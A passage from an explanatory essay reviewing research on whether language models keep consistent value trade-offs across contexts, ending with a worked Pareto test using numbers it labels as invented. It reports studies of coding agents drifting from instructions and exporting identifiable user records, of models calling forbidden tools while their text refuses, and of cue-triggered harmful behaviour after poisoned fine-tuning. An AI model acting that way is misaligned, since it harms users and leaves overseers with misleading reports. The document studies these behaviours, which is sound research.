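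*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) looks for such differences by fitting a separate utility function in each of five deployment contexts. It reports that models rank countries in a different order depending on the context. In a further test with 50 outcomes, the researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context. This gives the utility functions a common zero but not a common unit. If a model chooses more randomly in one context, its fitted utilities there can lie closer together even though its priorities are the same. Comparing exchange rates avoids this problem, because a change of unit affects both goods equally.

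### Values a model states and values it acts on

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared models' stated values with their choices. They listed 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. First they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, using five wordings of the question. Then they gave the models the 3,000 dilemmas in their AIRiskDilemmas set. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. If the model chooses to report the deception, that counts as a win for truthfulness over the values that favour silence. The researchers used these wins to rank the values, with a rating method like the one used for chess players.

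The rankings the models stated when asked directly were very different from those they revealed when they had to act. The correlation between the two was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Both models placed privacy 14th in their stated ranking and first in their revealed ranking.

Part of this gap may come from the question format. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". When the researchers allowed these answers only in the direct questions, the two rankings agreed more closely, and the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few firm choices remained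 to rank. A forced choice can therefore make a model look inconsistent when it has no strong preference.

Comparing a model's actions across settings is more useful for our question. Chiu and colleagues ranked each model's values separately in the five most common settings of their dilemmas, such as healthcare and education. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the five rankings was 0.76 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.69 for GPT-4o. Rankings from the five wordings of the direct question agreed less, at 0.55 for Claude and 0.63 for GPT-4o. The models' priorities were therefore fairly stable across settings, though every setting used the same form of dilemma.

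Priorities changed more with who was affected. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it concerned a human than when it concerned another AI, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower. A single utility function could fit this pattern. There may be good reasons to treat a person and a program differently, in which case Broome's rule would allow the two cases to count as different outcomes. More capable models distinguished less between humans and AIs.

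*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models completed a standard 40-item questionnaire about human values, then responded to scenarios in which two values conflict. GPT-4o scored how strongly each response expressed a value, from 1 to 6. Relative to the other values, tradition scored higher in the scenarios than in the questionnaire for all ten models, while conformity scored lower for nine, by about one point on average. When the researchers demanded an immediate and binding choice, the security score rose for all ten models and the tradition score fell for nine.

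These shifts are hard to interpret as changes in exchange rates. The questionnaire covers one value at a time, so a model can endorse all of them without showing how much of one it would give up for another. The demand for an immediate choice comes closer to testing this, because the scenarios set one value against another both with and without that pressure. But the prompt also included a warning that delay would lead to systemic failure, and anyone who believed it would have a reason to care more about security.

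Asking a model to describe its own behaviour doesn't help much either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as asking about the model itself. To learn a particular model's priorities, a tester has to observe its choices.

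### Conflicts between two values

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested trade-offs on a much larger scale. They took pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write over 410,000 requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising her board, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The answers diverged substantially for more than 70,000 of the requests.

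Five of the twelve were OpenAI models, and OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave. All five broke the specification in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Three models, one of which was among the five, judged this by majority vote, and any two of the judges agreed in only about 70% of cases. Some violations were unavoidable because the specification's principles conflicted. For example, models had to assume that users have good intentions and also avoid giving dangerous information.

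This study compares models with each other, so it can't show that any one model changes its priorities between contexts. It does suggest that this could happen when a specification leaves a trade-off open, because the model's training examples for coding may favor one side and those for customer support the other.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) tested how three models chose between values when giving everyday advice. All three consistently preferred exploration and growth to benevolence and connection. But they gave more weight to security and stability in advice aimed at women, and more weight to growth in advice about careers. The career shift may just reflect what people want from career advice. The shift for women is harder to justify unless the women had asked for safer options.

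*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trade-off changed during a single job. A coding agent worked through twelve tasks under an instruction that favoured one value, such as efficiency, over another, such as security, while comments in the code argued for the value ranked lower. When told to favour efficiency over security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth task. Comments that argued for efficiency over security had much less effect. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 gave way more readily to arguments for privacy than to arguments against it, while xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse and exported users' records without removing their identities.

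A single aim could explain much of this. Some comments warned of a failed security audit or a legal complaint, so an agent that already cared about security would have learned that the danger was greater than it thought. Saebo and colleagues did only limited analysis of causes and tested small codebases with somewhat contrived instructions.

### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on new examples, can produce sharper differences. Researchers had already found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful examples with harmless ones, fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes of which 20% were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7%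 of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on insecure code produced a similar pattern. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were harmful. When the researchers told the model to format its answers to the same questions as Python code, the rate was 22.3%. In another experiment, they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards its answers to ordinary questions were almost never harmful, and the rate with the Python instruction was 0.41%. The later training removed most of the problem, but harmful answers were still about ten times as common with the Python instruction as without it, so a tester who used only ordinary questions would have missed most of what remained.

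Models with access to tools can also refuse a request in their text but carry it out with a tool. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools for reaching sensitive data, such as patient records, and made requests the models should have refused. In some runs, the model used the forbidden tool and then refused the request in its final message. This happened 219 times even when the instructions stressed safety. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same behavior and attributes it to safety training that shapes a model's text but not its use of tools.

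Cartagena and Teixeira's scoring method allows another explanation. They judged the first message after all tool use had ended, so a model might have opened the records, seen what they contained and only then decided not to pass them on. That would mean the model was slow to recognize a problem, which doesn't require two aims. However, the tool descriptions stated in advance that the data was sensitive.

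### One aim or several

These results could mean that a model has separate aims that take effect in different contexts, or that it has one aim that calls for different actions when the facts or the user's wishes differ.

If a model has one aim, its priorities should change when it gets relevant information and stay the same when it gets an irrelevant cue. The word "fishing" gives a model no reason to offer harmful advice, so the recipe experiment is hard to explain with a single sensible aim. The security comments are harder to interpret because they may contain relevant information. A tester could put the same facts in the instructions for every task and leave only the urgent tone in the comments. If the agent still drifted towards security as the comments accumulated, new information wouldn't explain it.

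Someone who argues that a model has a single aim should also have to say, before seeing the results, which feature of the situation matters. If she says that models give women safer advice because women ask for safer options, men who ask for safer options should get the same advice. If she has to adjust her explanation for each new context, it can't predict behaviour. Shah's utility function has the same weakness because it fits any behaviour.

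Even when a model responds to an irrelevant cue, that doesn't show it has a second aim. The model in the recipe experiment gave bad answers more often when fishing came up, but nobody tested whether it would give anything up to bring about harm. A model can also carry behaviour into the wrong context by mistake. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on behaviour that was correct in its original setting, then tested them in settings where it was wrong. In the tests on gender equality, the rate of bad answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. These models failed to tell two contexts apart, which a model with a separate aim for each would have to do.

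Research on personas suggests how one network could acquire several aims. A persona is a character that a model portrays, and developers normally train a model to portray a helpful assistant. Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only when certain cues are present. In one experiment, they trained models to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without that instruction, the trained models rarely claimed to be Hitler. But some also claimed to be him when told never to adopt unexpected characters, so they seem to have responded to the instruction's wording rather than its meaning.

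*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures something similar inside three open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, using a direction in a model's internal activity that indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant persona. All three drifted away from that persona in conversations about therapy or the philosophy of AI. If aims belong to personas, sorting choices by task may be a mistake, because two support conversations could differ more from each other than a typical one differs from a coding task. Drift in internal activity doesn't by itself show that a model's trade-offs have changed, but a tester could record the model's position along this direction at each choice and see whether its exchange rates follow the persona or the task.

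A role that a user requested is even weaker evidence. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues told two models to treat one value as supreme, that value came first in all 20 cases, even when it was one the models otherwise ranked near the bottom, such as power. The models may have had no aim beyond following the instruction.

### Measuring exchange rates in two contexts

Nobody appears to have published a Pareto test of a language model that measures exchange rates in several contexts and then offers the model a better allocation. The studies above include parts of such a test. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a tester could carry out the whole test.

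A company uses one model both to maintain its billing program and to answer customers' questions about their bills. To check whether the model's priorities are the same in both jobs, a tester needs two things that each matter as much to the company in one job as in the other. She chooses computing time, which comes from one shared pool, and wrong bills, which cost the company the same whether a programming error or a support reply causes them. She uses only support questions that arrive by email, so that no customer is waiting for the model to finish.

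In the course of real tasks, she offers the model an optional check that will prevent one wrong bill. She varies the length of the check and makes each offer 100 times in each context:

| Length of the check | Times accepted in coding | Times accepted in support |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 98 | 90 |
| 5 minutes | 95 | 30 |
| 8 minutes | 80 | 6 |
| 12 minutes | 20 | 1 |

The exchange rate is the length at which the model would accept half of the offers. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives a rate of 10 minutes per wrong bill in coding and about 4.3 minutes in support.

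Altogether, the model prevented 420 wrong bills in 2,129 minutes. If it had run the shortest checks first, it would have completed all 400 of the three-minute and five-minute checks and 20 of the eight-minute ones, preventing the same number of wrong bills in 1,760 minutes. With 20 more eight-minute checks, it would have prevented 440 wrong bills in 1,920 minutes, which is still less time than it used.

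Some of this waste comes from inconsistent choices within each context. In coding, for example, the model accepted some twelve-minute checks and turned down some eight-minute ones. To measure this part, the tester calculates how much time the model could have saved while preventing the same number of wrong bills in each context as before, which is 105 minutes in coding and 45 in support. The remaining 219 minutes can be saved only by moving effort from coding to support, and only this part suggests that the model has two exchange rates.

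She should also check whether chance could have produced the 219 minutes. For each length of check, she can shuffle the labels "coding" and "support" among the recorded answers and repeat the calculation, perhaps a thousand times. If the shuffled records almost never give a figure that high, the difference between contexts is real, though it may still have an innocent cause.

### Ruling out other causes

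The company may have told the model to be thorough in coding and quick in support. If so, the conflict is in the company's instructions, which the model is only following. To check this, the tester should repeat the offers with the same instructions in both contexts.

Differing beliefs can have just as large an effect. Suppose the model would spend 10 minutes to prevent a wrong bill in either context but thinks that a support check works only half the time. It would then accept support checks of up to 5 minutes, close to the observed 4.3. The tester should therefore show the model the same record of how often the checks succeed in both contexts, and ask it in each how likely a check is to work.

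She can't assume that those probabilities will be coherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests forecasts by looking for a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the forecaster's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. The researchers asked an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, 14 questions about a stock on each of 100 occasions. On 48 of those occasions, someone betting against its forecasts could have guaranteed a profit of at least 0.1% of the money staked. Like the Pareto test, this method finds waste without a common scale for several aims, but here the waste comes from beliefs.

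*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that models' answers also depend on the form of the question. The models judged what a described person would pay for things and which offers she would prefer, and no single utility function fit all their answers. If the tester asked for a price in the coding context and a choice between two offers in the support context, she might measure two different exchange rates even if the model had only one.

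Finally, the model may have made a mistake in arithmetic or misread the offer. The tester can work out the cost per wrong bill and include it in the prompt. Adding these controls one after another might give the following rates, in minutes per wrong bill:

| Conditions | Coding | Support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 10 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Same instructions | 9.6 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Same evidence about the checks as well | 9.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
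| Costs worked out as well | 9.3 | 7.2 | 2.1 |

In this invented case, the controls explain more than half of the original gap. Conflicting aims could explain the remaining 2.1 minutes, though the tester may have overlooked another cause.

### Offering the model a better allocation

The last step is to present the model with a specific change in both contexts and let it decide whether to make it. For example, the model could drop 25 of the eight-minute checks in coding and add 35 of the five-minute checks in support. This would free 200 minutes, use 175 of them, and result in 10 fewer wrong bills overall.

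If the model accepts in both contexts, it probably values the same totals in each and had failed to take the other job into account. Giving it a single budget for both jobs might be enough to stop the waste.

Suppose instead that the model accepts the change in support but refuses it in coding. When it works on code, it may care only about wrong bills that the code causes, and the change would add 25 of those. The model would then weigh wrong bills differently in the two contexts, although the company weighs them the same everywhere. The change would still save the company money, but it would not be a Pareto improvement by the model's own utilities. This would be evidence that the model has separate aims. To find out whether the model also wastes effort by the standards of those aims, the tester would have to look for a change that advances each aim, as releasing both hours does in the shared-hour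 example.

Some models agree to almost anything a user proposes, so the tester should also offer the opposite change, which would use 25 more minutes and lead to 10 more wrong bills. If the model accepts that too, its agreement to the first offer is weak evidence of a preference. She should then use the better allocation for a while before offering individual checks again. If the model agreed to that allocation but still turns down most five-minute checks in support, it has not changed how it makes those choices.
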